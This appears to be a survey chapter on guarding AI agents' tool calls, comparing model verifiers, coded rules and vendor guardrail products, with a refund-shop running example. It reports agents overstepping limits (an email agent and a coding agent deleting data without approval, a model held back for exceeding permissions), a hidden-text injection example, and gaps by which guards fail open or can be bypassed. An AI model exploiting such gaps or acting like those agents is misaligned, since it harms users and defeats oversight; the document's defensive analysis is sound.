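In the mistakes the researchers read in detail, the verifier twice passed a call that broke the policy because it accepted something the agent had written. In one case, the agent had wrongly claimed that a gift card could cover a $192 fare difference. The airline's own software rejected both calls, so no harm resulted. A Gemini verifier also blocked a valid change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" instead of the single word "yes". The unguarded agent completed that task in all four trials, and the guarded one in only one.

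The median check that passed a call took 8 seconds with GPT 5.4, 11 with Claude and 19 with Gemini, and whole tasks took 40%, 49% and 66% longer than without a guard. When GPT 5.4-mini checked GPT 5.4's calls, tasks took almost no longer than without a guard, but pass^4 was 52% instead of 58%. In the *NOMOS* tests, the model verifier, a reimplementation of PolicyGuard, took 74% longer than compiled rules.

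### PolicyGuide steers the whole workflow

PolicyGuard acts only when the agent proposes a state-changing call, which is sometimes too late. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the agent repairs a phone by giving the customer instructions. If it tells the customer to reset the network settings before checking for airplane mode, it breaks the required order without making a call that a guard could block.

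The researchers behind PolicyGuard addressed this in *PolicyGuide*, an August 2026 paper. A language model first turns the policy into a graph of steps. For the refund shop, the path could be to identify the order, look it up, check for earlier refunds, state the amount and card, get the customer's confirmation, issue the refund, and verify that it went through. Before the agent answers each customer message, a verifier does the following:

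1. It lists the customer's open requests.
2. It picks up each request at the step where it stood after the previous message.
3. It moves past every step that the conversation and tool results show to be complete.
4. At the first incomplete step, it stops and tells the agent what to do next.

Ordinary code stores each request's position, so the verifier doesn't have to work it out again from a long conversation. These are the pass^4 results with GPT 5.4 as agent and verifier:

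| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The differences between PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard in airline and retail could be due to chance. The telecom gain is far too large to be chance, and it fits the researchers' explanation. They count 27 of the 50 telecom requirements as dependent on the order of steps, compared with 2 of 43 in airline and 1 of 28 in retail.

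The graph and the verifier worked much better together than separately. On a 40-task telecom test set, pass^4 was 25.0% for the unguarded agent and 67.5% with PolicyGuide. It was 32.5% when the agent had the graph in its prompt but no verifier, and 35.0% when the verifier used the policy document instead of the graph.

*PolicyGuide* also includes an audit of near misses. These are the shares of state-changing calls that lacked a required lookup, in successful runs on action tasks:

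| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 25.4% | 32.5% | 15.6% |
| Retail | 47.6% | 47.3% | 34.7% |

In the airline row, PolicyGuard seems to have made near misses more common. The earlier paper found a fall from 33.8% to 29.1% for the same agent. The results differ because the earlier paper counted calls in failed runs as well as successful ones. The audit is therefore weak evidence for or against PolicyGuard.

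PolicyGuide had the lowest rate, but about one in six of its airline calls still lacked a lookup. In telecom, where the audit couldn't detect any differences, two of the researchers wrote a separate checklist of required steps. With PolicyGuide, 56% of runs reached the right outcome and followed every step in order, compared with 18% for the unguarded agent.

PolicyGuide is better at advising an agent than at blocking its calls. The software removes the first unauthorised state-changing call after each customer message and sends the agent corrective advice, but it then lets further calls through until the customer writes again. When the researchers forced the agent to repeat a blocked call immediately in 13 saved conversations, the call ran every time. A shop using PolicyGuide would still need a guard that blocks every unauthorised `issue_refund` call. Its customers would also wait longer,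 since conversations took more than five times as long as with the unguarded agent.

### Google's semantic governance policies

Google offers a model verifier as a commercial product, currently in preview. As Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* explains, a company writes its rules in plain language, and a model compares each proposed call with those rules and with what the user asked for. If the call fails either check, the agent receives a denial message in place of the model's response, and the verdict and the reasons go into a log. The comparison with the user's request is on by default and works even if the company has written no rules.

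Google's example is a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send emails and delete drafts. The team's one rule is that the quarter's results may go only to company addresses until the earnings announcement.

| Proposed call | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Allow |
| Email the results to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail account | Deny, because of the rule |
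| Delete drafts, as hidden text in a planning document instructs | Deny, because the user didn't ask for it |

Code could easily check the email addresses. The model is there to decide whether a message contains unreleased results, which may be hard to tell from the wording.

In the refund shop, checking the agent's actions against the user's request wouldn't stop a customer who asks for too much, so the shop would depend on its own written rules. The model also relies on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the written rules, so it can't detect that another member of staff refunded the lamp yesterday if the agent hasn't looked up the order.

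Deepti Sehrawat, a Google software engineer quoted by Help Net Security, warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. She recommends starting with a dry run, in which the company reviews verdicts before enforcing them, and keeping other controls in place. The shop would compare the verdicts with what its own staff would have decided. But a dry run can't show how the agent would respond to being blocked.

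Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* likewise presents these policies as an additional layer of security. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* lists them beside the company's ordinary access permissions, and its gateway can use both. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires the agent to call its model with streaming turned off. The verifier doesn't evaluate streamed replies, which arrive piece by piece as the model produces them, so a developer who turns streaming on to make a chat feel faster could lose the check.

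### Guards trained for the task

General-purpose models are slow and expensive to run on every call, so a developer might prefer to train a smaller one. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, generated the training examples in simulated workplaces whose databases can be reset after each run:

1. A program fills in a rule template, such as "each transfer must not exceed $500".
2. An attacker model writes a request designed to produce a call that breaks the rule, or one that keeps it.
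3. An agent that hasn't seen the rule proposes a call, and the simulated workplace runs it.
4. A language model labels the call as compliant or violating. A coded check also examines it, and the researchers discard any call that the code can't decide.
5. The guard trains on equal numbers of compliant and violating calls. It sees only what it would know before the call runs.
6. Attack strategies that prove useful go into an archive for the next round.

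The resulting dataset, PolicyGym, covers ten types of rule, including amount limits, time windows and access to other people's records. Every violation in the test set uses a tool that the policy permits, so a guard can't do well just by recognising forbidden tools. After ten rounds of training, the researchers compared their guard, built on the open model Qwen3-14B, with several alternatives:

| Method | Test cases where a violation got through | Legitimate cases refused |
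|---|---|---|
| No guard, policy in the agent's prompt (Claude Sonnet 5) | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B as guard, after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Training more than halved the number of violations the guard missed, but it doubled the refusals of legitimate cases. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The guard also did poorly on an outside benchmark of compliant and non-compliant runs by groups of agents. It wrongly blocked something in 12 of 18 compliant runs, compared with 11 before training, so most of this problem predated training.

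Shang and colleagues argue that a trained guard is useful when a company has a written policy but no code to enforce it. However, a coded check could decide every case in their test set, so the set can't show whether such a guard handles clauses like (f). The guard learned to approximate rules like clauses (a) and (d) from their wording. The researchers didn't compare it with a full set of coded checks, which they say developers can still use directly where they exist.

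### Combining uncertain judgements with coded rules

A verifier that returns only "met" or "not met" doesn't show how close each decision was. Suppose the agent proposes a $20 goodwill payment, and a model estimates a 15% chance that the customer hasn't confirmed it and a 40% chance that the inconvenience wasn't serious. The shop wants to refuse any payment that is at least 50% likely to break the policy.

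| Method | Chance of a violation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each clause separately | 15% and 40%, both under the limit | Allow |
| Combine them, assuming the two problems are independent | 1 − 0.85 × 0.60 = 49% | Allow |
| Combine them, assuming the worst | 15% + 40% = 55% | Refuse |

The worst case is that the two problems never occur together, so their probabilities add. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) gives a way to calculate this worst case for complicated rules. The method starts from logical rules of the kind that FORGE uses, and allows some facts to have a probability instead of being true or false. Facts determined by code have a probability of 0 or 1 in the same calculation, so if the amount is certainly over the limit, the chance of a violation is 100%, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the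 other clauses.

In the paper's example, an agent redacts file A, merges it with file B and sends the result outside the company. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is 27.2%. In the worst case it is 30%, because the redaction might fail only when file A is sensitive and file B isn't. A company that blocks any transfer with a leak risk of 30% or more would therefore allow this one under the first calculation but block it under the second.

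Assuming that failures are independent is especially risky when the same safeguard runs twice. If a redaction tool misses a name 10% of the time, it may well miss the same name when run again on the same file, which would leave the risk at 10% rather than the 1% that independence would imply. Likewise, a model asked twice whether a customer agreed may make the same mistake both times.

Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. The resulting risk estimate can be too high but never too low. On two sets of recorded agent runs, their method caught every run whose worst-case risk was over the limit, and at least 98% of the runs it flagged were over the limit. A method that assumed the facts were independent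 missed 8% to 40% of the runs over the limit. Their calculation took under a third of a second on average.

These figures show that the approximation is accurate, but not that it would prevent real leaks. The researchers generated the probabilities at random and tested only runs small enough to calculate an exact answer. On long runs the worst-case risk can climb towards 100%, and the guard would then block everything. The method also assumes that an attacker can't influence how often the classifiers make mistakes. This is a poor assumption for the refund shop, since customers choose the words that the model interprets.

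### The case for coded rules

Code can check many clauses that seem to need a model's judgement. PolicyGuard reports that 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements can't be checked from a call's arguments alone, but its catalogue shows that 10 of those 29 need only the result of an earlier lookup. A coded guard with access to the airline's records could check those 10, along with the 14 that concern only the arguments. The other 19 involve the dialogue, and a company can settle some of those by changing the interface, for example by adding a confirmation button.

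Code is also hard to manipulate. When the researchers had simulated customers claim that a supervisor had already approved their request, the number of refusal tasks that PolicyGuard got right in all four trials fell from 24 to 21. Code that compares an amount with a price isn't affected by such claims. It also makes no arithmetic mistakes about gift cards and runs in milliseconds.

The most important advantage of a coded rule is that its mistakes are repeatable. If a rule refuses a legitimate refund, a developer can reproduce the refusal, correct the rule and add a test. When a model makes the same mistake, the developer can reword its instructions, but can't be sure that the change fixed this case without breaking others.

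### The case for judgement

If someone translates a policy into code badly, the rule applies the mistake to every customer. Suppose the shop replaced "serious inconvenience" with "more than seven days late". Applied consistently, the rule would pay the customer who was abroad and refuse the one whose birthday present arrived after the party, and the shop wanted neither result. Some policies use words like "serious" so that someone will consider the circumstances.

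A model can also go back to the original policy when a rule doesn't fit the case. In the PolicyGuard experiments, removing the policy document and enforcing the checklist strictly raised the share of blocked calls from 44% to 60%. The verifier no longer had the context it needed to identify which items didn't apply.

A model can judge things the agent does without calling a tool, such as giving instructions in the wrong order, and the PolicyGuide results in telecom show how much this can matter. Models make mistakes, but if no rule can express a clause, the alternatives are to send every case to a person or to leave the clause to the agent proposing the payment. A separate model that reads the whole conversation is better than relying on the agent and cheaper than using a person.

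For the refund shop, code can decide clauses (a) to (d), and a button can settle clause (e) wherever the website allows one. Clause (f) needs a model or a member of staff, but code can still limit goodwill payments to one per order, of at most $20, so a customer who talks the model into a payment gains no more than that on the order.

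## How tool-call checks fit with other guardrails

Guardrails are runtime protections that include guards on tool calls and filters on what the customer writes and what the agent replies. Ordinary computer security, such as credentials with limited permissions, also restricts what an agent can do. To compare these protections, suppose a customer writes, "My lamp arrived broken. It cost $120, please refund it." The lamp cost $80, but the model copies the customer's figure and proposes a $120 refund to card-4417.

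| Protection | Information it uses | What it can stop | The $120 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | The policy document | Nothing for certain | The model had clause (a) and broke it |
| Input filter | The customer's message | The message | Passes, because this is an ordinary complaint |
| Guard on tool calls | The call and the order record | The call | Refused, because 120 is more than 80 |
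| Human approval | Whatever the approval screen shows | The call | Depends on the screen |
| Credentials | Who is calling, and which operation | Operations the credential doesn't cover | Passes, because the agent may issue refunds |
| Sandbox | Files, processes and network connections | Access to anything outside a boundary | Passes, because the refund tool may contact the payment service |
| Output filter | The agent's reply | The reply | Too late, because the money has gone |

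Human approval could be as effective as the guard, but only if the approval screen shows the price. A staff member who sees only "Refund $120 to card-4417?" has no reason to refuse. Credentials could also block more than the table indicates. If the payment service accepts refunds only against the original charge and up to the amount charged, the service itself will reject the $120 refund.

Other mistakes need other protections. For example, only an output filter could stop the agent from promising $120 in a message. But with several protections, the same clause may appear in several places. When the shop raises its daily limit from $500 to $600, someone has to change the prompt, the guard and perhaps the threshold for human approval. Baracaldo found no system that manages policy across all these layers.

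### Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails

The first guardrails for language models checked text, because a chatbot without tools can do harm only through what it writes. Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) is one of Meta's Llama 2 models, trained to classify both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. It receives the conversation and a list of harmful categories, such as violence or illegal weapons, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and names any category that applies. Because the categories are part of the input, a developer can change them without retraining the model.

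The customer's message about the lamp fits none of those categories. Adding a category for excessive refunds wouldn't help, because the conversation doesn't contain the real price.

NVIDIA's toolkit, which Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) described in *NeMo Guardrails*, also controls the course of a conversation, using dialogue flows that a developer writes in a language called Colang. A model reduces each user message to a short standard form, such as "ask for refund", and the toolkit looks for a flow that starts with it. The flow can specify a reply or run a function, such as one that looks up the order before the chatbot answers. However, the flow starts only if the model interprets the message correctly.

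Coded rules are also useful for filtering text. Baracaldo contrasts a list of forbidden words, which a program can enforce exactly, with a ban on hateful speech, which needs a trained classifier. She considers both methods suitable and sometimes worth using together.

### Guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK

*Guardrails and human review* describes four kinds of control in the Agents SDK, OpenAI's library for building agents: input guardrails, output guardrails, tool guardrails and human approval. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. For example, if a reception agent passes the customer to a refund agent, an input guardrail on the refund agent never runs. OpenAI therefore recommends placing checks next to the tool that causes the side effect.

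According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a reference page for the TypeScript version, input guardrails run at the same time as the agent by default. This reduces the delay for the customer, but the agent may have already issued a refund by the time the guardrail detects a problem. A developer can make the agent wait for the guardrail to finish by setting `runInParallel` to `false`.

A tool guardrail is a function that runs before or after a tool. It can allow the call, reject it with a message to the model, or stop the run. The developer writes the function, so it can look up the order and apply `within_price_paid`. Tool guardrails cover only tools that the developer has defined as functions, not the SDK's built-in shell, its computer-use tool, or the tools that OpenAI hosts.

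The sample guardrail on the same reference page shows why guardrails should be tested. It is meant to block requests for help with maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so it blocks everything else instead. The matching example in *Guardrails and human review* is correct.

When a call needs human approval, the SDK pauses the run and returns its state, which the application can store. Someone may approve the call hours later, so the shop should check the order record again just before transferring the money.

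### Permission rules and hooks in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has three kinds of permission rule. Deny rules block a call, ask rules require the user's approval, and allow rules let a call run without asking. The program checks them in that order and stops at the first match, so, as in Cedar, a specific allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. The program enforces these rules regardless of the model's instructions.

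If a deny rule names a whole tool, Claude Code removes that tool from the model's context before the model can propose a call. A narrower rule leaves the tool available and blocks only the matching calls. Organisations can set rules centrally, and a user's own settings can't override them.

Permission rules compare a call with fixed text, so they can't look up what a customer paid, but a hook can. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, a `PreToolUse` hook runs a script, web request, model prompt or other check before a tool call. The hook receives the call as data and can deny it. If a script finishes normally without returning a decision, the call still has to pass the permission rules. Even if a hook approves a call, it can't override a deny rule.

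A Claude Code hook can use a tool on an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common protocol. This kind of hook fails open, so if the server isn't connected or the tool returns an error, Claude Code notes the error and carries on. A shop that relied on such a hook to check refunds would lose the check whenever the server went down. A deny rule doesn't depend on an outside service, but it can't compare the refund with the price.

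Ask rules work only if people read the approval requests. Teaching slides from UT Austin warn of prompt fatigue, where people see so many requests that they stop reading them. The slides recommend deciding once which actions need a person's approval, instead of clicking through prompts. Claude Code also has an automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. This reduces the number of prompts, but the classifier can make mistakes.

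### Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon's service for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, puts its checks in a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the feature's full release in March. The rules are separate from the agent's code, so a compliance team can change them without changing that code. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service can draft rules from plain English, compare them with the tools' schemas, and use automated reasoning to look for rules that are too permissive, too strict or impossible to satisfy.

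AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes an example policy meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less" by a user called John, but the Cedar condition is `context.input.amount < 500`. The policy therefore refuses a refund of exactly $500, a mistake that a test at that amount would reveal.

The rule also can't compare the refund with the order. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an ordinary Cedar rule in AgentCore can use the caller's identity and the call's input, but developers can't define new types of record. The earlier Cedar example, which read `resource.paid` from the order, wouldn't work here because the resource has to be the gateway.

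A second language, Dogwood, adds the history of the session. This rule, modelled on an example in AWS's *Temporal policies*, covers clauses (b) and (c):

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"lookup_order"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.order: context.input.order,
      output.payment_method: context.input.account
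    }
};
```

The rule permits a refund only if the agent has looked up the same order in the past hour and the lookup returned the same card. Another line could require the refund to equal the price the lookup returned, but this would rule out partial refunds. Because the rule relies on the earlier lookup, it wouldn't detect later changes to the order.

According to InfoQ (2026), the service evaluates the condition against the recorded events and passes the result to Cedar, which makes the decision. Dogwood can also count events and add up amounts. InfoQ warns that a total of completed transfers misses any that are still running, so three transfers of $2,000 that arrive together don't count against each other. The rule should add up requests instead.

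A total of requested refunds already includes the current request. With a $500 limit, a customer's second $200 refund brings the total to $400. If the developer's condition adds the current amount again, the result is $600 and the check blocks a valid refund.

Dogwood can't enforce clause (d). Its windows can last up to 24 hours, but they include only events from the same session, and the application chooses where a session begins. Adding or changing one of these history-based rules also ends open sessions, and the next session starts with an empty history. The shop would have to enforce its daily limit inside `issue_refund`.

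Here is how the mechanisms in these three products compare on the refund policy:

| Mechanism | Facts that a rule can use | Clauses it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents SDK tool guardrail | Anything the developer's code can look up | (a) to (d), and (e) if a button records the confirmation |
| Claude Code permission rule | The tool's name and the text of the call | None |
| Claude Code hook running a script | Anything the script can look up | (a) to (d), and (e) with a button |
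| AgentCore rule in Cedar | The caller's identity and the call's input | None |
| AgentCore rule in Dogwood | The same, plus earlier calls and results in the session | (b), (c), (a) for full refunds, and (e) if the confirmation is a recorded call |

AgentCore rules can also use scores from content filters, such as an estimate of how likely a message is to be a prompt injection. A developer can combine such a score with a limit on an argument in one rule, though this doesn't make the score more reliable.

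### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced in April a free, open-source toolkit for governing AI agents with coded policy checks, identity controls and sandboxes. Microsoft treats this as separate from building agents, which is the job of its Agent Framework. The announcement refers to a list of ten risks for AI agents, published the previous December by the security organisation OWASP, which includes tool misuse and identity abuse.

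Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* describes the toolkit as seven packages that teams can install separately, so a team could add the policy checks first and a sandbox later. A third-party summary, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, describes checks on messages between agents as well as on tool calls. For example, a rule could apply to a message in which one agent tells another that the customer has confirmed a refund.

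The summary also gives a typical time of 0.012 milliseconds to evaluate a single rule, far less than a model verifier needs. That figure excludes fetching the order record, which would take longer than evaluating the rule. It also doesn't measure how many harmful calls the toolkit stops.

### IBM's Governance by Construction

Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, describe a policy system for CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM. It has five kinds of policy, each acting at a different point in a run:

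| Policy | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Intent Guard | Before the agent plans anything | Ends the run if the request is forbidden |
| Playbook | While the agent plans | Adds a procedure to the prompt |
| Tool Guide | Before the agent uses its tools | Adds advice to the tools' descriptions |
| Tool Approval | After the agent writes code, before the code runs | Pauses for a person if the code uses a sensitive tool |
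| Output Formatter | Before the reply | Replaces or restructures the answer |

In the paper's demonstration, a user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database, and the Intent Guard ends the run. Tool Approval gives a second chance to stop a destructive action, because it examines the code the agent is about to run rather than the user's request.

Only these two policies can prevent a tool call. A Playbook could instruct the refund agent to look up the order first, and a Tool Guide could add that a refund mustn't exceed the price paid, but the model might follow neither. Shlomov and colleagues criticise other systems for depending on the model's compliance, but half of their own design depends on it too. As described, none of the five policies compares an amount with an order record, so the person approving the $120 refund would decide whether it went through.

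The researchers tested the system on 27 insurance tasks (OAK) and 26 office tasks (BPO). These are the shares of tasks that the agents completed:

| Model | OAK, without → with policies | BPO, without → with policies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75% → 100% | 49.2% → 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% → 96% | 28.5% → 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% → 96% | 50.0% → 68.5% |

A separate experiment with GPT-OSS-120B on BPO gave slightly lower success rates than the main results, at 46.2% with no policies, 71.8% with two and 78.2% with all five. The difference suggests that success rates can vary by several points between sets of runs.

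Much of the improvement on the BPO benchmark came from better instructions. One policy warned the agent about data sources that often returned errors, and another told it to consult several sources before counting records. A third made it decline questions that its tools couldn't answer. These policies address failures that occurred on the same benchmark, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller. The figures also measure completed work, not how often the system stopped a forbidden action.

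### When one tool can do almost anything

Rules about arguments suit `issue_refund`, which does only one thing. But a single shell call can read the customer list, change a file and contact another computer, and its only argument is the text of the command. This is why LeanGuard stopped so many shell commands on DTap.

Claude Code splits a compound shell command into parts and checks each part against the rules, and it asks for approval if it can't parse the whole command. Even so, Anthropic describes rules that restrict a command's arguments as fragile. A deny rule blocks the usual way of running a program, but it isn't a security boundary around that program. Similarly, rules about files cover Claude Code's own file tools and the commands it recognises, but not every script that might open a file.

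A sandbox restricts what a command can reach, however the command is written. According to a University of Vermont support page on Claude Code, Claude Code evaluates permission rules before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on a shell command and every process it starts. The sandbox doesn't cover the agent's built-in tool for reading files, so protecting a confidential file requires both a permission rule and the sandbox.

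The sandbox is much less precise than a rule about a tool call's argument. It can block all connections to the payment service, but it can't allow an $80 refund and refuse a $120 one. If the shop's agent needs a shell to prepare reports, the shop can keep the payment credential on the server that runs `issue_refund` and block the shell's access to the payment service. The guard then only has to check refunds that go through the tool, which it can do accurately.

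A tool may also do more than its description covers. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) collects evidence about a tool before an agent may use it. It starts with the tool's description, which it treats as untrusted, then records the tool's system calls, observes the tool's effects in a trial run, and analyses the source code. It then applies logical rules to this evidence to decide whether to allow the tool. One example rule rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network.

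The rules were tested on 16 tools, eight of them malicious versions that kept the harmless originals' descriptions. With everything except the source code, the rules judged about 14 of the 16 correctly (88%). Adding the source code exposed more risky behaviour but also led to more refusals of powerful, harmless tools. A separate set of rules for tool use during a task judged all 20 test scenarios correctly, including some where two actions were acceptable separately but dangerous together. Two other methods, one using risk scores and the other a language model, also got all 20 right, so the scenarios don't show which method is best.

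### Two deletions and a shelved model

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted a large number of her emails. She had asked it to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. By her account, the agent lost that instruction when it shortened a long conversation to fit the model's limits. She wrote that she couldn't stop it by sending messages from her phone and had to go to the computer. These details come from her own posts, and her explanation of the cause is plausible but hard for outsiders to check.

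The agent lacked an approval step outside the model. Yue's requirement existed only as text in the conversation, where a summary could omit it. Deleting an email is a specific action, so a tool-call rule could have held it until the user confirmed. An ask rule like those in Claude Code would have been enough, provided the agent had no other way to delete emails.

In the April case, Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent in the editor Cursor had deleted the company's production database, along with backups stored in the same place. He said the agent was working on a routine task in a test environment and used an access token that had permission to delete production data. This account also comes mainly from the person affected.

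The credential was the main failure here, because a token for routine work shouldn't be able to delete a production database. Backups that the same token couldn't delete would have limited the damage. A tool-call rule would have helped only if it could recognise the deletion, which is easy for a tool called `delete_database` but much harder when the agent sends the request through a general command. The hosting company was better placed to check, since its system received an explicit request to delete the data and could have required a person to confirm it.

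In the third case, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a September 2026 Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it had permission to do. The tests don't show how often it would exceed those limits in ordinary use.

A tool-call rule can enforce scope if someone has written it down. For authorised security testing, *Guardrails and human review* recommends comparing each call's target, action, arguments, caller and time with the approved plan. A person should decide ambiguous cases, and the system should refuse the call if the review times out. OpenAI also recommends separate limits on files, networks and identities. Developers have to build these protections into their own applications, because the Agents SDK doesn't automatically include the reviewer from Codex,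 OpenAI's coding agent. Withholding the model avoided relying on every developer to build them correctly.

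## What checks do to an agent's reliability

An agent that refuses every request never breaks a prohibition, but it never issues a refund either. To judge a guard, a developer therefore has to measure three things separately:

| Measure | What it counts | An agent that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Runs without a forbidden call | 100% |
| Task success | Runs with the right outcome | 0% on legitimate requests |
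| Consistency | How often repeated runs of a task end the same way | 100% |

pass^k measures both success and consistency, because the agent has to succeed in all k attempts. A guard can improve one measure and worsen another. For example, LeanGuard blocked every forbidden call, but agents completed fewer retail tasks with it. NOMOS reduced violations in retail tasks without changing the success rate much. PolicyGuard helped mainly with requests that the agent should refuse.

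### The break-even point for over-blocking

Suppose the agent proposes a forbidden call in 10% of tasks and completes the other 90% correctly. A guard catches 95% of the forbidden calls, and in half of those cases the agent then finds a permitted way to complete the task. The guard also ruins 2% of the legitimate tasks by refusing a call that the policy allows. A run with a violation counts as a failure, even if the customer is happy. These are the results for 10,000 tasks:

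| Outcome | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with no forbidden call proposed | 9,000 | 8,820 |
| Completed after a correct refusal | 0 | 475 |
| Failed because a forbidden call ran | 1,000 | 50 |
| Failed because of a refusal | 0 | 655 |
| **Success rate** | **90%** | **93%** |

If v is the share of tasks with a forbidden call, c the share the guard catches, r the share of those the agent recovers from, and f the share of legitimate tasks the guard ruins, then:

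success = (1 − v)(1 − f) + v × c × r

The guard raises success only if f is below vcr / (1 − v), which is 0.0475 / 0.90, or about 5.3%. If it ruined 8% of legitimate tasks, success would fall to 87.6%, although violations would fall from 10% to 0.5%. The break-even point also depends on the agent. If a better model proposed a forbidden call in only 1% of tasks, the guard would lower success once it ruined more than about 0.5% of legitimate tasks.

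If every run has the same, independent chance of success, the guard raises pass^4 from 0.90^4 = 0.66 to 0.9295^4 = 0.75. But real tasks differ, so suppose instead that the agent attempts a forbidden call on the same 10% of tasks every time. Without the guard, it always succeeds on the other 90%, so pass^4 is 0.90. A coded guard would probably make the same 2% of legitimate tasks fail on every run. If chance determines on each run whether the guard catches the forbidden call and the agent recovers from the refusal, pass^4 with the guard is 0.882 + 0.10 × 0.475^4, or 0.89. This is slightly lower than without the guard, even though average success still rises to 93%.

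### Four coded gates on the airline tasks

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured these effects on τ²-bench's airline tasks. The airline's cancellation tool doesn't check the policy, so it cancels a non-refundable reservation without an error, and the agent may tell the customer that everything went well. In 78% of the failed runs, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. Some of these runs may not have involved policy violations, because an agent can also leave the database wrong without causing an error by booking the wrong flight or failing to act.

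The researchers added four small coded checks, which they call gates. Each gate reads the database before a state-changing call runs and can refuse the call. The researchers counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the call.

| The gate refuses | Refusals | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a reservation that isn't eligible | 161 | 100% |
| Changing a record that the agent hasn't read | 90 | 78% |
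| Removing bags, or charging the wrong price for them | 42 | 5% |
| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. When the researchers removed the five candidate gates one at a time, only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate. Removing the passenger gate raised it by 4 percentage points, even though all nine of that gate's refusals were correct. Either the agent recovered badly from those refusals or differences of this size are partly noise.

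With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the four gates together raised success from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. Another 750 runs with each setup gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gates also made the agent more consistent:

| | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without gates | 29.6% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| With four gates | 42.0% | 29.4% | 26.0% |

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked an action. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 could be due to chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates passed it in all 16 runs, and those without passed at most one of 16. In another task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five runs.

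GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result comes from a single experiment, and the 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates still blocked a call in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs.

Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks they used to write them, so the repeated runs don't show how well the gates would work on new tasks. On eight tasks that the researchers picked for their violations, the gain was 30 points instead of 12.4. In the retail domain, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be due to chance, but one gate had a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

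Unlike LeanGuard, the gates fail open, so if one crashes, the call runs anyway.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to separate reliability from average accuracy. They defined twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same |
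| Robustness | How much accuracy drops when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and distinguishes successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a constraint, and how serious the violations are |

The score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. For a task run five times, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails all five, so the score means little without the success rate.

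The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where a minor violation counts 0.25 and a severe one counts 1. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere couldn't offset a rare disaster. But frequent minor violations and rare severe ones can still produce the same safety score. An agent that commits only minor violations, in 4% of tasks, scores 0.99, and so does one that commits only severe violations, in 1% of tasks, though a shop would probably care far more about the severe ones.

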